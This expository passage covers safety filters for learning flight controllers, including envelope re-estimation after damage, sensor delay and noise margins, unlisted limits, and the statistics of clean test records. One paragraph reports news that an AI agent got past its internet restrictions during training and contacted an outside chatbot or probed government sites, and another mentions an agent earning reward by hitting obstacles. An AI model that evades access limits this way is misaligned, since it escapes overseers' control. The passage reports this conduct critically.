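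After damage, the envelope must also be re-estimated quickly. *Real-time Trajectory Optimization of Impaired Aircraft based on Steady State Manoeuvres* (2024) describes a neural network that estimates an impaired aircraft's whole envelope in about 2.2 seconds. That is fast for such a calculation, but an aircraft descending at 20 m/s falls 44 metres in that time, more than the 40 metres it needed for a full pull-up before it was damaged. It is quicker to estimate only the part of the envelope around the present condition and repeat this as the aircraft moves, but according to the same paper, an aircraft guided in this way may eventually cross the true boundary. A designer should therefore prepare a cautious envelope in advance for the filter to use until a better estimate is available.

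Continuing to learn after a fault can make control worse. In the simulated icing test in *Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault Tolerant Flight Control*, the robust version of the controller still completed its climb, with height errors of about 20 metres and a 13% loss of speed. The adaptive version, which kept learning, moved the elevator further, made larger height errors and settled on a worse policy. Even the robust version's loss of speed matters, because lift varies with the square of speed. Icing cut the wings' maximum lift at a given speed to 70% of normal, so at 87% of normal speed they could produce only about 53% of their previous maximum lift.

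### Delay, noise and what the sensors miss

A correct model can still produce the wrong decision if its inputs are wrong. Suppose the filter receives height readings that are half a second old. An aircraft descending steadily at 20 m/s is then 10 metres lower than its reading. A pull-up at 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop the descent. If the filter starts it when the reading reaches 40 metres, the aircraft is only 30 metres above the floor and passes through it at 10 m/s.

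Most of this loss is avoidable if the delay is known. The filter has a record of the commands it sent during the last half second, so it can use the model to calculate the present state from the old measurement. The remaining loss comes from motion the model can't predict. For example, a downdraft of up to 1 m/s² during that half second adds about 2 metres to the height the aircraft needs. If the delay is unknown or varies, the designer has to assume the longest one.

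The filter needs a margin for noise in each measured quantity. If height may be wrong by 5 metres and descent speed by 1 m/s, the filter has to assume the lower height and the faster descent. At a measured 20 m/s, it must then act at 49 metres instead of 40. At 40 m/s, the same errors add 13 metres, because a small error in speed uses up more height when the descent is fast.

Often the largest possible error is unknown. If the height error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 metres, a margin of 6 metres fails about once in 740 readings, or every 74 seconds at ten readings a second. An isolated bad reading may do little harm, because the next one is probably better and an aircraft descending at 20 m/s has fallen only 2 metres by then. An altimeter with the wrong pressure setting is more dangerous, since it can read too high every time. Averaging reduces random noise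 but not this kind of bias, and an average of the last ten readings is 0.45 seconds out of date, during which the aircraft falls 9 metres.

Some quantities have no sensor. A filter with sensors for height and descent speed but not airspeed has to allow for the slowest airspeed the aircraft might have. If the aircraft could be flying at its stall speed, no height is certain to be enough. The designer has to add an airspeed sensor or ensure in some other way that the aircraft stays well above stall speed.

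A missing measurement can even leave the filter with no command that is safe in every possible case. An aircraft sinking near the ground should raise its nose if its wings are still lifting normally, but lower it if they have stalled. Without a measurement that distinguishes the two cases, either command could be fatal. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues mention shields designed for partly hidden states, but note that these require the relevant dynamics to be known. It is better to keep the aircraft out of conditions where the right command depends on something the filter can't measure.

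### Limits that nobody wrote down

A filter enforces only the limits its designers wrote down. If the list covers height, speed, load and angle of attack, the filter will let the agent fly into another aircraft, because the list doesn't cover other traffic. Learning makes such gaps riskier, since an agent may learn that it can earn more reward by doing something dangerous that isn't on the list. In Hunt and colleagues' cleaning task, the monitor stopped the agent from hitting obstacles for extra reward only because collisions were on its list.

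A correction can also break a limit that nobody listed. A hard pull-up may be within the structural limit and still throw loose cargo around the cabin. Mballo and colleagues say that engineers establish flight envelopes mainly through flight tests. Those tests covered manoeuvres people thought worth trying, and a learning agent may combine commands in ways that no test pilot did. Designers can look for missing limits by training the agent in a detailed simulator and having experts examine any unusual behaviour that earns a high reward. This will find some missing limits, but nobody can show that the list is complete.

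Writing a limit down doesn't by itself enforce it. The Press Trust of India (September 2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that OpenAI stopped a training run that month after a software agent got past its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The company then paused other training of its most capable models. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (Associated Press, September 2026) links the pause instead to agents that had probed US government sites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident more safeguards were in place. That is the right order, because the protection has to work before the agent explores again. But the company's own confidence is a weaker standard than a proof or a measured failure rate.

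### What a clean test record proves

Suppose an aircraft completes n flights without breaking a limit. If each flight independently carries a probability p of a violation, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 flights without a violation, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is about 0.1% per flight. If the true rate were higher, such a record would occur less than 5% of the time. A single violation in 3,000 flights raises the bound to about 0.16%. To support a rate of one violation per billion flight hours, the aircraft would have to fly for 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a violation.

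The calculation assumes that the flights are independent and that future flights will resemble them. Three thousand flights in calm air support no conclusion about flying in icy conditions. A learning agent's policy also changes between flights, so a clean record under an earlier policy may not apply to the current one. The record is more useful if the policy stays fixed during the test, or if the designers test the filter against commands chosen to challenge it.

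A proof from a model covers every state and every sequence of commands in the model, including those that no test would reach, and it can hold for a policy that doesn't exist yet. In ordinary Pac-Man, for example, the robust shield gives 95% confidence that no policy it permits has a risk above 5%. Testing could support the same figure for one finished policy, but only after the agent had run it for about 60 episodes without a failure. However, the proof covers nothing outside the model, whereas a flight test can reveal a slow sensor or a weak actuator that nobody thought to include.

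Tests are more informative when they check the assumptions of the safety proof as well as count violations. If the proof assumes that every pull-up reaches at least 5 m/s², engineers can measure each pull-up at a safe height. A single measurement of 4.8 m/s² refutes the assumption without endangering the aircraft, while a count of violations might have stayed at zero for thousands of flights.
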